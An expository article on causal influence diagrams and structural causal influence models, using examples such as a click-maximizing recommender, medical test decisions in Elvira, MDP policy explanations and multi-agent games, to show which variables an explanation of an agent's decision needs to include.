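# Causal influence models for explaining the decisions of single and multiple agents

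## What an influence diagram says about a decision

A causal influence model is a diagram, with equations behind it, of a situation in which an agent has to choose. It shows what the agent knows when it chooses, what the choice changes, and what the agent is trying to obtain. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, such as the software that picks the next post in a social media feed. Researchers use these models to explain why an agent chose one action over another, and how that action affected the people and programs around it. No explanation can mention every variable, so whoever gives one has to decide which variables it must include. Omitting the wrong variable can make an explanation misleading even if every statement in it is true, and a causal influence model gives a way to check for such omissions.

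Influence diagrams began in decision analysis, the branch of management science that helps people structure hard choices. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), Howard and Matheson date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward work with decision trees. In their original paper, *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in 2005), they aimed for a description that computers could process and people without technical training could read.

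### Nodes, information links and policies

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, so following the arrows between its variables never leads back to the starting point. It has three kinds of nodes. A chance node is a variable that the agent does not set, such as the weather. A decision node is a choice that the agent makes. A utility node is a number that the agent wants to maximize. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link and means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses.

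*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The utility is the person's fitness, which depends on the recommended intake and on physical activity. The program cannot measure activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker, and activity affects that count. The diagram therefore has an information link from step count to intake and none from activity to intake. The missing link shows that the program has to choose without knowing how active the person is.

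A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. It assigns a probability π(d | pa) to each action d for each combination pa of values that the agent might observe. An influence diagram specifies probabilities for the chance and utility nodes but not for the decision. Adding a policy gives every variable a probability distribution and so determines the expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the sum of the utilities. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

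Take a recommender that shows each user either a plain post or a political post and wants clicks. The setting follows an example in *Agent Incentives* (2021), and the numbers are invented. The plain post stirs the user's opinion with probability 0.1, the political post with probability 0.6. The chance of a click depends on both the post and the opinion:

| Post | Click probability, calm user | Click probability, stirred user |
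|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Political | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The diagram has a decision node (the post), a chance node (the opinion) and a utility node (the click). Arrows run from post to opinion, from opinion to click, and from post directly to click. Expected clicks are 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 for the plain post and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 for the political post. This recommender observes nothing about the user, so its policy is a probability q of showing the political post. Its expected clicks are 0.33 + 0.11q, which is highest at q = 1, so the optimal policy is to show the political post every time.

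The explanation "It chose the political post because that post gets more clicks" is correct, even though the political post doesn't get more clicks than the plain one in either state of mind. In the table, a calm user clicks on the political post less often, and a stirred user clicks on both equally often.

### What the graph alone can rule out

Some variables can be left out of an explanation based on the graph alone, even if no probabilities are known. A test called d-separation shows when one variable carries no further information about another, given a set of other variables. It checks whether that set blocks every path between the two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction.

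Whether a path is blocked depends on how neighbouring nodes along it are arranged and which variables the agent knows. In a chain, A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path. Suppose the calorie program also receives an estimate of walking distance that other software calculates from the step count alone. The path is activity → step count → estimate, so a program that already has the step count learns nothing more about activity from the estimate. In a fork, A ← B → C, knowing B also blocks the path. Step count is informative about fitness because activity affects both, so a program that could see activity would have no use for the step count. In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless the agent knows B or one of its descendants. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are unrelated, but once the agent knows the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake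 makes a burglar less likely. Knowing that the security company has called also opens the path, because the alarm triggers the call.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set whatever the probabilities are. If a path stays open, some choice of probabilities makes the two variables dependent, as Everitt and colleagues set out, but the actual probabilities may not. The graph can therefore prove that a variable is safe to omit, but not that it has to be kept. This is why requisite observations differ from material ones. An observation is requisite if the graph alone cannot rule out that it is useful to the decision, and material if the best attainable expected utility would be lower without it.

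### When the arrows stand for causes

Nothing so far requires the arrows to be causal. *Influence Diagrams* gives a procedure for reversing arrows with Bayes' rule, the formula for turning the probability of steps given activity into the probability of activity given steps. In the calorie program, this procedure can make the arrow run from step count to activity. The joint probabilities, the answers from the d-separation test, and the program's best recommendation for each step count all stay the same, so the new diagram is as good as the original for making the decision.

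The reversed diagram gives all the same probabilities as the original, but it fails to explain the decision because it doesn't show that the program responds to how active someone is. In the original diagram, if the person took up running, the step count would rise and the recommendation would change with it. In the reversed diagram, no arrow leads from activity towards the decision, so the recommendation would stay the same.

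*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) notes that influence diagrams can represent both informational and causal relationships. In a causal influence diagram (CID), arrows into decisions show what the agent observes, and all other arrows stand for causal effects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on whether developers can get an AI system to report what it knows, still uses this definition, in nearly the same words.

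Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote that much of the older literature requires arrows to be causal only downstream of the decision, which is enough to compare the results of different actions. The reversed calorie diagram meets this weaker requirement, since neither activity nor step count is downstream of the recommendation, but it still gets the program's response wrong. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* works through cases of this kind. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the underlying difference in *incentives from a causal perspective*. Influence travels only forwards along a causal arrow, while information can travel either way, since wet ground is evidence of rain and vice versa.

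### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A CID with probabilities attached can predict what will happen on average, but working out what would have happened to one particular user takes equations. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal influence model (SCIM) as a CID together with a noise variable for each node, a probability distribution over the noise, and a function for every variable except the decisions. Each function determines its variable's value from the variable's parents and noise variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise variables, which are independent of one another. Once a policy supplies a function for the decision, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Carey and colleagues point to forerunners in the statistician Philip Dawid's functional influence diagrams and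 in the "Howard canonical form" of decision analysis.

In the recommender example, two ten-sided dice can supply the noise. The user becomes stirred if the opinion die shows 1 after the plain post, or 1 to 6 after the political post. A calm user clicks if the click die shows 1 to 3 after the plain post, or 1 or 2 after the political post. A stirred user clicks if it shows 1 to 6 after either post. These rules reproduce all the probabilities in the table.

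An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its function in the equations with a constant and so cutting it off from its usual causes. Setting a variable is different from seeing it take a value, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) has a good example in which the two favor different treatments. Physicians give treatment A to their oldest patients and treatment B to everyone else, and age also affects recovery. With one choice of numbers, none of the patients on A recover and a quarter of those on B do, which makes B look better. Yet 40 percent would recover if every patient were given A, and only 20 percent if every patient were given B. The recorded recovery rates are misleading because age affects both the treatment and the outcome. Since a SCIM requires independent noise terms, age can't be left in the noise and needs its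 own node. The definition therefore settles part of the question of what to include, because any common cause of two variables in the diagram has to be in the diagram too.

This problem doesn't arise for the recommender, because it chooses a post without observing the user. Expected clicks are 0.44 whether we set the post to "political" or only observe that the recommender showed a political one.

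A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same circumstances if some variable had been different. In a SCIM, "the same circumstances" means the same noise. Suppose a user saw the political post, became stirred and clicked, and we want to know whether they would have clicked on the plain post. From what happened, we can infer that both dice landed between 1 and 6. With the plain post, the user would have been stirred only if the opinion die landed on 1, which has a one in six chance, and would then certainly have clicked. In the other five cases, the user would have stayed calm and clicked only if the click die landed on 3 or less, which happens half the time. The total probability of a click is 1/6 + 5/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. This is higher than the 0.33 for users in general because a user who clicked on one post was probably more inclined to click.

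This answer depends on each user having the same dice for both posts, though. If each user had a separate pair for each post, every click rate in the table would be the same, but the dice for the political post would give no information about the dice for the plain one, and the answer would return to 0.33. No amount of data on who clicked after which post could distinguish between the two sets of equations, so counterfactuals about a single user require an assumption beyond the probabilities.

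### Separating a post from its effect on opinion

A nested counterfactual lets one variable take the value it would have had under a different action. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. One can ask how the students would have done if the lecture had been offline but attendance had been what it would have been with the lecture online. Everitt and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through the chosen variable and another that has all the remaining effects.

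In the recommender example, we can split the post into two copies, one that acts on the user's opinion and one that appears on the screen. If users see the plain post but hold the opinions that the political post would have produced, expected clicks are 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they see the political post but hold the opinions that the plain post would have produced, expected clicks are 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

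| Post on the screen | Opinions as after the plain post | Opinions as after the political post |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Political | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The plain post does better in both columns. The political post does better overall, 0.44 to 0.33, only because it moves users from the left column to the right. If it had no effect on opinion, an optimal recommender would never show it. An explanation that covers posts and clicks but omits opinion is therefore misleading, because it suggests that users prefer political posts, when the recommender actually gains by changing users' opinions.

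How much of the lead comes from opinion depends on whether the opinions or the post are changed first. If the opinions change first, while the plain post is still on the screen, they add 0.15 (statisticians call this a natural indirect effect), and switching to the political post then subtracts 0.04. If the post changes first, it subtracts 0.09, and the opinions then add 0.20. The total is 0.11 in both cases, but the opinions add more in the second because stirred opinions increase clicks more for the political post than for the plain one. In either order, the change of post itself reduces clicks.

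These sums multiply the chance of an opinion by the chance of a click given that opinion, which is valid because the noise terms are independent. Unlike the 7/12, they are the same whether each user has one pair of dice or two. They would be wrong if some unrecorded mood made people both easier to stir and more likely to click. The diagram would then need a node for mood, just as the clinic example needed one for age. Ordinary records would not reveal the mistake either, because no user ever sees one post while holding the opinion that the other would have produced.

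The recommender places no value on a stirred opinion in itself, which may be why opinion is easy to forget. In the procedure for building diagrams in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, a variable that contributes no value of its own gets no value node, though it may still matter through what it causes.

### Single events and repeated choices

The values 0.48 and 0.24 are averages over users, but people often want an explanation of a single event. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, and their example of imagining is a driver who asks whether the hard brake prevented the accident. The driver is asking about an actual cause, which is an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case.

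The definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the version that Halpern later simplified, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both really happened.
- Some change to the event would have prevented the outcome, possibly while certain other variables stay at the values they really took.
- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

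Allowing other variables to be held fixed handles cases with backups. Suppose an automatic brake would have engaged had the driver done nothing. The car would have stopped either way, so a simple test of whether the outcome depended on the driver would not count the driver's braking as a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that the automatic brake stayed off, the car would have crashed without the driver's braking, so the braking was an actual cause of the car stopping.

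With one pair of dice per user, the political post is an actual cause of the click for five in every twelve users whom it stirred and who clicked. The other seven would have clicked on the plain post too. So the political post can be the right choice for the recommender on average without having caused the click that a particular user asks about.

Many agents make repeated decisions, which are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. For example, a shop manager who checks the stock each evening, decides whether to reorder and collects the day's profit is in an MDP, since today's order changes tomorrow's stock. Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw a single step of an MDP as a CID in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. An information link runs from the current state to the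 action, arrows run from the state and action to the next state, and another arrow runs from the next state to the reward. An MDP assumes that the current state captures everything in the past that is relevant to the future. Anyone who specifies an MDP therefore makes a large decision about what to leave out, and any explanation based on that MDP leaves out the same things.

### What the agent responded to, what it sought and what it did to others

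"Why did it show me that?" can mean several things, and the answers need different variables.

A user who asks why they were shown a post may want to know what the agent responded to. The recommender so far has had nothing to respond to, so we now let it observe each user's type. Excitable users behave as in the table above. Steady users are stirred by either post with a probability of only 0.1. For a steady user, the political post gets an expected 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 clicks, against 0.33 for the plain one. The recommender will therefore show plain posts to steady users and political posts to excitable ones. Under that policy, an intervention that changed a user's type would change the post. The intervention has to come after the agent has settled on its policy, as Everitt and colleagues specify, because the question is how a fixed policy responds to a change in the world. "Because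 you are excitable" is a correct answer to the user's question, but it leaves out what the recommender stood to gain.

What the agent acted to achieve lies downstream of the decision. Everitt and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast. He responds to the weather but cannot influence it. His choice does influence how green the grass is, but he cannot respond to the greenness because it comes after his choice. Similarly, the recommender can respond to the user's type but cannot influence it. The user's opinion lies on the path from post to click, and the nested values show that the recommender gains through its effect on that opinion. This is called an instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the agent's action affects the agent's utility through that variable under every optimal policy. It does not require the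 program to have anything like a plan to agitate people.

What an action did to others is a separate question from why the agent chose it. Suppose a second recommender has users who are excitable, as before, but who click on the political post with probability 0.44 and on the plain post with probability 0.33, whatever their opinion. Its diagram therefore has no arrow from opinion to click. This recommender also shows excitable users the political post, stirs the opinions of 60 percent of them, and gets as many clicks as the first, but here the stirred opinions are a side effect. An explanation of its choice can leave out opinion, but an account of its effect on users cannot. The totals do not distinguish the two recommenders, so someone would have to check whether stirred users click more often than calm ones after seeing the same post.

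In this example the user only reacts. When others also make choices and have their own utilities, the diagram needs decision and utility nodes for each of them, which makes it a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits them with the first synthesis of game theory and Pearl's approach to causation, and describes SCIMs as a later refinement of that work.

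## Explaining the advice of expert systems

Expert systems are programs that give advice on matters for which people would normally consult a specialist, and the earliest ones could explain what they did. MYCIN, a medical program that reasoned with if-then rules, let users ask how it had reached a conclusion or why it was requesting more information, and answered by listing the rules involved. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, describe an experiment from the MYCIN project showing that physicians are very reluctant to take a machine's advice if they don't understand how the machine reached it.

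Influence diagrams made the advice of expert systems harder to explain. In the 1980s, researchers showed that MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty was inconsistent and could give wrong results. A sounder alternative was to use influence diagrams or Bayesian networks, which are similar graphs with only chance variables. A computer may solve an influence diagram through thousands of sums, products and maximizations that bear little resemblance to how a doctor thinks. The solution gives the best action for each set of observations and its expected utility, but no reason that a doctor or a plant operator could check.

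### Questioning a diagram in Elvira

Several Spanish universities developed Elvira, a public program for building and explaining these models. In *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, Luque and Díez use it to analyze a small medical decision problem. A doctor decides whether to test a patient for a disease and then, knowing the result, whether to treat. One utility is the patient's quality of life, which depends on the disease and the treatment, and the other is the burden of the test.

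Elvira colours the links by the direction of their effect. The link from disease to test result is red because the disease makes a positive result more likely. The link from disease to quality of life is blue because the disease lowers it. The link from treatment to quality of life is purple because the effect has no fixed direction. Treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't, which is why the doctor needs information before choosing.

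After solving the diagram, Elvira replaces each decision with a chance node that follows the optimal policy, so a user can enter a finding and see how the other probabilities change. For example, when the test result is positive, the probability of disease is 70 percent and all patients receive treatment. The expected utility is 81.05, which is lower than for patients in general because a positive result makes disease more likely. Bars for the general population stay on the screen for comparison.

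In Elvira, a finding describes a group of patients as an outside observer would see them, without telling the doctor anything new. If the user enters "disease present", Elvira shows that all such patients get the test but some may go untreated, because the test misses some cases. Luque and Díez contrast this with an earlier method, in which the same entry means that the doctor knows about the disease from the start, so the best strategy is to treat everyone without testing. Both answers are correct, but a user who confuses them will misread the explanation.

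Elvira also lets the user impose a policy that isn't optimal. Luque and Díez added this after a medical expert asked why their model advised against a certain test. They wanted to show him the chance of disease after a positive result, but the optimal policy never included the test, so there was no such result to enter. Once they imposed a policy that included the test, they found that even a positive result left the chance of disease too low to justify treatment.

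A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose treatment adds 30 points of quality of life for a sick patient and takes 20 from a healthy one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 20/50, or 40 percent. Five percent of patients have the disease, and the test detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. The doctor would withhold treatment whatever the result, so the test is a burden with no benefit. The result is a requisite observation, because we can't rule it out from the graph, but it isn't material. An explanation that answers the expert needs to include only the chance of disease after a positive result and the threshold for treatment.

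*Explanation of Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams in Elvira* (Lacave, Luque and Díez, 2007) describes using Elvira's explanation tools to build medical models and teach probabilistic reasoning. As evidence that the tools are useful, Luque and Díez cite their own experience of finding errors and answering collaborators' questions. Elvira displays the whole diagram, and the user has to work out which parts matter.

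### From 15,552 columns to five leaves

Even reading the solution of a large diagram is difficult. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging* (Luque, Díez and Disdier, 2016) presents a model of the most common type of lung cancer. The best treatment depends mainly on whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Every patient has a CT scan, and the doctor can then order up to five more tests: a needle biopsy through the airway wall, a PET scan, an ultrasound from inside the airway, another from inside the gullet, and a surgical inspection.

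The treatment policy has to give an action for every combination of test results and decisions about tests. The CT scan has two possible results. The other five tests have three each, counting "no result" for when the doctor didn't order the test. Three of the decisions about tests have two options, and the joint decision about the two ultrasounds has four. The table therefore has 2 × 3⁵ × 2³ × 4 = 15,552 columns. Most of them describe impossible situations, such as a positive PET result for a patient who never had a PET scan.

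To condense the table, the software replaces each decision with a chance node that follows the optimal policy, then builds a tree one step at a time and prunes every branch that earlier choices rule out. Luque, Arias and Díez (2017), in *Synthesis of Strategies in Influence Diagrams*, present the method and report a tree of only five leaves for the lung cancer model. These are the five leaves when the model takes costs into account:

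| CT scan | Needle biopsy | Airway ultrasound | Treatment | Chance that the nodes are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Not done | Chemoradiotherapy | 99% |
| Positive | Negative | Positive | Chemoradiotherapy | 98% |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Surgery | 2% |
| Negative | Not done | Positive | Chemoradiotherapy | 97% |
| Negative | Not done | Negative | Surgery | 7% |

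The last column, which is not part of the tree, comes from applying Bayes' rule to the test accuracies in the 2016 study, and it helps explain the treatments. Patients with clear nodes who survive surgery can expect 5.75 quality-adjusted life years, against 2.64 with chemoradiotherapy. For patients with affected nodes, the two treatments are nearly equal, at 1.17 years with surgery and 1.25 with chemoradiotherapy. After allowing for deaths during treatment and for costs, chemoradiotherapy is better only if the chance of affected nodes is above about 91 percent. A positive CT scan alone raises that chance to 55 percent, so surgery is still better.

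The test accuracies also explain why the biopsy is done only after a positive scan, when it detects 78 percent of affected cases, compared with 4 percent after a negative scan. The biopsy is also cheaper, at 80 euros, while the ultrasound costs 620. The tree shows a doctor what to do, but it omits the probabilities, benefits and costs that justify this advice.

The lung specialist who helped build the model agreed with its choice of treatments. He was surprised that it recommended a biopsy after a positive scan, which departs from current practice, but he thought the idea deserved discussion. His agreement is weak evidence that other doctors would accept the results, because he co-authored the study and was the only expert to evaluate them.

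PET scans don't appear in the tree. Luque and colleagues warn that the model might recommend them in some cases if it had arrows from the PET result to the accuracy of later tests. PET can also reveal cancer elsewhere in the body, which the model doesn't cover. Someone who sees only the tree can't tell whether PET is missing because it isn't worth its cost or because the diagram leaves out some of its benefits.

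### Choosing the most relevant variable

An operator dealing with an emergency in a power plant needs a reason for a specific action in a specific situation. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) describes a training program that recommends actions to operators. The program uses a factored MDP, a Markov decision process whose state consists of separate variables. In an earlier experiment with a plant simulator, trainees who received advice with explanations written by an expert needed significantly fewer trials to reach the goal without errors than trainees who received advice alone.

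Writing explanations by hand takes an expert a long time, so the researchers looked for a way to automate it. They noticed that the expert always began with the variable that was most important in the current situation. To find this variable automatically, they compare the current state s with its neighbours, which are the states that differ from it in only one variable. The relevance of a variable X is the largest change in utility that comes from changing X alone:

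relevance of X in s = max |V(s′) − V(s)|, over all neighbours s′ that differ from s only in X

V is the expected utility from that state onwards under the optimal policy. The program calculates the relevance of every variable and selects the most relevant one. Suppose the water level in a boiler is low, the pressure is normal, and the state has a value of 40. The value would be 90 if the water level were normal and 25 if the pressure were high. The relevance of water level is therefore 50 and that of pressure is 15, so the explanation starts with the water level.

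Elizalde and colleagues also tried a policy-based rule, which selects the variable whose changes would most alter the optimal action. They compared both rules' selections with an expert's in 30 representative states and reported generally strong agreement. They preferred the utility rule because its results were more specific and very accurate.

However, the utility rule can select a variable that doesn't affect the choice of action. Suppose a change in the demand for electricity would alter the value of the state by 60, but the same valve setting is best at any level of demand. The utility rule would select demand, while the policy rule would give it a relevance of zero. The policy rule is therefore better for explaining to an operator why the program chose an action. The utility rule is better at showing what makes the situation serious, which may be why it matched the expert.

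### Proving an action best with the fewest statements

A single variable may be a good starting point for an explanation but not enough to justify the action. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, require an explanation to prove that the recommended action is optimal, using as few statements as possible. Each statement says that the action is likely to lead to a certain situation about λ times. Where possible, it adds that no other action would lead there more often, or that none would lead there less often. The number λ is the expected number of visits to that situation, with later visits counting for less if the MDP discounts the future.

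The statements work as a proof because the expected utility of a policy is the sum of λ × r over all the situations, where r is the reward in each. An explanation includes some of these terms and leaves out others. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, define the value of an explanation E by assuming the worst about everything it omits:

V_E = (sum of λ × r for the situations in E) + (sum of λ × r_min for the situations left out)

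Here r_min is the lowest possible reward. The explanation is sufficient if

V* ≥ V_E > Q(s₀, a) for every action a other than the recommended one

where V* is the expected utility of the optimal policy from the current state s₀, and Q(s₀, a) is the expected utility of taking action a now and following the optimal policy afterwards. To find the smallest sufficient set, the program ranks the statements by their gain, λ × (r − r_min), and adds them in that order until V_E is higher than the value of the next best action.

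For example, suppose a student must choose between two pairs of courses, A and B, and the program has the following invented numbers. The reward for not meeting a requirement is 0.

| Requirement | Reward | Chance with pair A | Chance with pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass six courses | 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Cover three subject areas | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Pair A is worth 85 + 18 = 103 and pair B is worth 70 + 19 = 89, so the program recommends A. The statement about passing six courses has the highest gain, 85, but this is less than B's 89, so it isn't sufficient alone. Adding the statement about subject areas brings the total to 103 and completes the proof. If B gave only a 0.60 chance of passing six courses, it would be worth 79, and the first statement alone would be enough.

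The statement about subject areas is a strange reason to choose A, because B is better on that requirement. The explanation includes it only because the proof assumes the worst case for anything left out. The student also never sees the figure of 89 that the proof must exceed, so the explanation is "sufficient" only for someone who already knows the values of the alternatives.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a real course-advising model, with 117.4 million states, and on a program that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. In course advising, 134 explanations needed one of the four possible statements and 48 needed two. None of the 382 handwashing explanations needed more than six of the 19 possible statements. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In course advising, the second-best action's value averaged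 46 percent of the best action's when one statement was enough, and 81 percent when two were needed.

Short explanations were not always clear. In one, the reason for giving no prompt was that this would lead to a situation without a prompt about 12.71 times. That figure is a discounted count over up to 100 steps, so a caregiver could hardly check it by watching.

The researchers also showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisers. The program's explanations received 111 sets of ratings:

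- In 59 percent, the student understood the explanation without any other information.
- In 76 percent, the student believed it was accurate.
- In 71 percent, the student said it provided extra information that helped with the decision.
- In 69 percent, the student wanted more information than it gave.

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57 percent chose the advisers' and the program's together, 32 percent the advisers' alone and 11 percent the program's alone. The study measured opinions, so it shows that students found the explanations useful but not whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

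Many of the students who wanted more information asked about their interests, career plans and the difficulty of the courses. The model included none of these, so no selection of statements could have covered them. Others wanted to know why the program recommended its choice over theirs. Khan and colleagues extended the program to answer this question by giving the same statements for both options. In the example above, the student would see that A is better for passing six courses and B for covering three areas.

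### What these methods left out

None of these methods requires the arrows to be causal, although Lacave and Díez note that people find causal models easier to understand. Luque and colleagues drew their lung cancer diagram from an expert's knowledge of causes, but the method that produces the tree uses only the probabilities. Reversing an arrow, as in the calorie example, would therefore give the same five leaves.

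For course advising, the lack of causal analysis could make the recommendations themselves wrong. The probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. If students interested in a subject are more likely both to choose its courses and to pass them, the records will make those courses look easier than they would be for a student who takes them on the program's advice. This is the same problem as with age in the clinic example, but here the missing variable is interest in the subject, which students asked about. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't justify the model's probabilities or rewards.

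The rules for selecting content can also leave out how an action achieves its result. For example, the recommender gains clicks by stirring users' opinions, but its only reward is for a click. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore that the political post leads to a click about 0.44 times, which is as high as for any other action. This proves that no other action is better, but it leaves out opinion. The power-plant rule would also leave out opinion, because it selects from the variables that describe the situation before the action, and the post changes opinion afterwards. Elvira would show the opinion node, but the user would have to notice that it matters.

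These methods also explain only the choices of one decision-maker, or several decisions made toward the same goals. The handwashing program decides when to prompt, and the person at the sink decides whether to follow the prompt, but the model treats that person's behaviour as chance. The caregiver can therefore learn from an explanation what is likely to happen if the program stays silent, but not what the person wants or whether someone who expects a prompt will wait for it.

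## Why players in a game care about their moves

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) can show how the handwashing program and the person at the sink affect each other, because each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduces MAIDs with a story about two neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard would block the view. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he sees whether it is sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

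In the diagram, Alice decides whether to poison the tree and whether to build the patio, and Bob decides whether to call the doctor. Alice's best policy depends on Bob's, so we can't find it by looking at her utility alone. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

### Whose policy an explanation needs

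When Alice decides whether to poison the tree, she has to consider how likely Bob is to call a doctor if it gets sick. Koller and Milch say that one decision strategically relies on another if changing the policy for the second can change which policy is best for the first. Alice's decision relies on Bob's, but his doesn't rely on hers. He can see whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, the cause makes no difference to its chances of survival.

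An explanation of why Alice poisoned the tree therefore has to include what she expected Bob to do. But an explanation of why Bob called the doctor can leave out Alice's policy, because knowing what she did wouldn't change what he should do for the tree.

Koller and Milch give a test for strategic relevance that uses only the graph. To check whether Alice's decision relies on Bob's, we give Bob's decision an imaginary parent that stands for his choice of policy. We look for an open path from that parent to any of Alice's utilities that her decision can affect, given her decision and everything she knows when she makes it. If every path is blocked, her decision doesn't rely on his, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. As with d-separation, an open path shows only that her decision relies on his for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

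A player who sees another player's move may still need to know that player's policy to interpret the move. Suppose one player looks at a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and decides whether to bet. A second player sees the bet but not the card. If the first player bets only on high cards, a bet means the card is high. If the first player bets on every card, the chance of a high card after a bet is still one in two. If the first player bets on all high cards and half of the low ones, the chance is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two in three. In the graph, the bet is a collider between the card and the first player's policy, so seeing the bet opens the path between them.

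Strategic relevance also makes games easier to solve, because a program can work out the decisions in order. In the story of the tree, it can find Bob's policy first, then Alice's policy for the patio, then her policy for the poison. Koller and Milch tested this approach on a game in which people own plots of land on both sides of a road. Each owner sees what the two nearest owners to the north have built, then chooses one of three types of building. With four owners, a tree of all possible courses of the game has 6,561 endings. With 34 owners, the tree would have 3⁶⁸ endings, but the program solved that game in about an hour and 21 minutes.

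Each owner's decision relies on only two others, those of the neighbours across the road and directly to the south. An explanation of one owner's decision can therefore start with these two neighbours' policies, however long the road is, although those policies rely on others in turn.

### Four reasons to prefer one move to another

Strategic relevance shows whose policies matter to an agent, but not what the agent can gain from its own move. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what must be true of a MAID for an agent to care about a decision. An agent cares about a decision if, for at least one thing it might observe, two of its actions lead to different expected utilities.

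Pfeffer and Gal identified four reasoning patterns, each an arrangement of paths in the graph. In the descriptions below, A is the agent whose decision we want to explain and B is another agent.

- Direct effect: a path of arrows runs from A's decision to A's utility without passing through another agent's decision. For example, a commuter takes an umbrella and stays dry.
- Manipulation: a path runs from A's decision to B's decision and on to A's utility. Another path runs from A's decision to B's utility without passing through B's decision. For example, a father offers his daughter money to mow the lawn. The offer changes what she gains by mowing, and her mowing gives him a tidy lawn.
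- Signalling: a path runs from A's decision to B's decision and on to A's utility. A also has information about a variable that matters to both agents, and B can't learn everything about that variable from its other observations. For example, a mountain guide who has read the avalanche forecast recommends one of two routes, and a client who hasn't read it chooses the route for both of them.
- Revealing or denying information: a path runs from A's decision to B's decision and on to A's utility. A's decision also affects something that B observes, and that observation depends on a variable that matters to B. For example, the owner of a painting doesn't know whether it is genuine, but decides whether a bidder's expert may examine it. The bidder reads the expert's report before making an offer.

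The father changes what his daughter stands to gain, while the guide and the owner change what someone else believes. The guide knows the forecast, but the owner doesn't know whether the painting is genuine and can only control how much the bidder finds out.

The patterns also show what belongs in an explanation. We can explain the commuter's decision about the umbrella without mentioning anyone else. An explanation of the father's offer has to include his daughter's decision and what the money is worth to her. An explanation of the guide's recommendation has to include the risk of an avalanche, even though the guide can't affect it.

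### Policies that ignore irrelevant information

Whether an agent cares about a decision depends on how the other agents behave. Suppose Alice wants Bob to order tea, and Bob chooses between tea and coffee based on the colour of her scarf. The colour doesn't affect how much he enjoys either drink, and it gives him no information about anything that does. Alice has a reason to care which scarf she wears, but her decision fits none of the four patterns.

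Pfeffer and Gal exclude such cases by considering only well-distinguishing strategies, where "strategy" is the game theorist's word for a policy. An agent with a well-distinguishing strategy treats two situations differently only if the difference matters to its decision. Bob's rule about the scarf is not well-distinguishing. Every game has at least one Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies, so the restriction never leaves a game without a solution.

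Pfeffer and Gal proved that, under this restriction, if a decision shows none of the four patterns, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. They also proved that if a decision shows at least one pattern, the agent cares about it for some probabilities and utilities.

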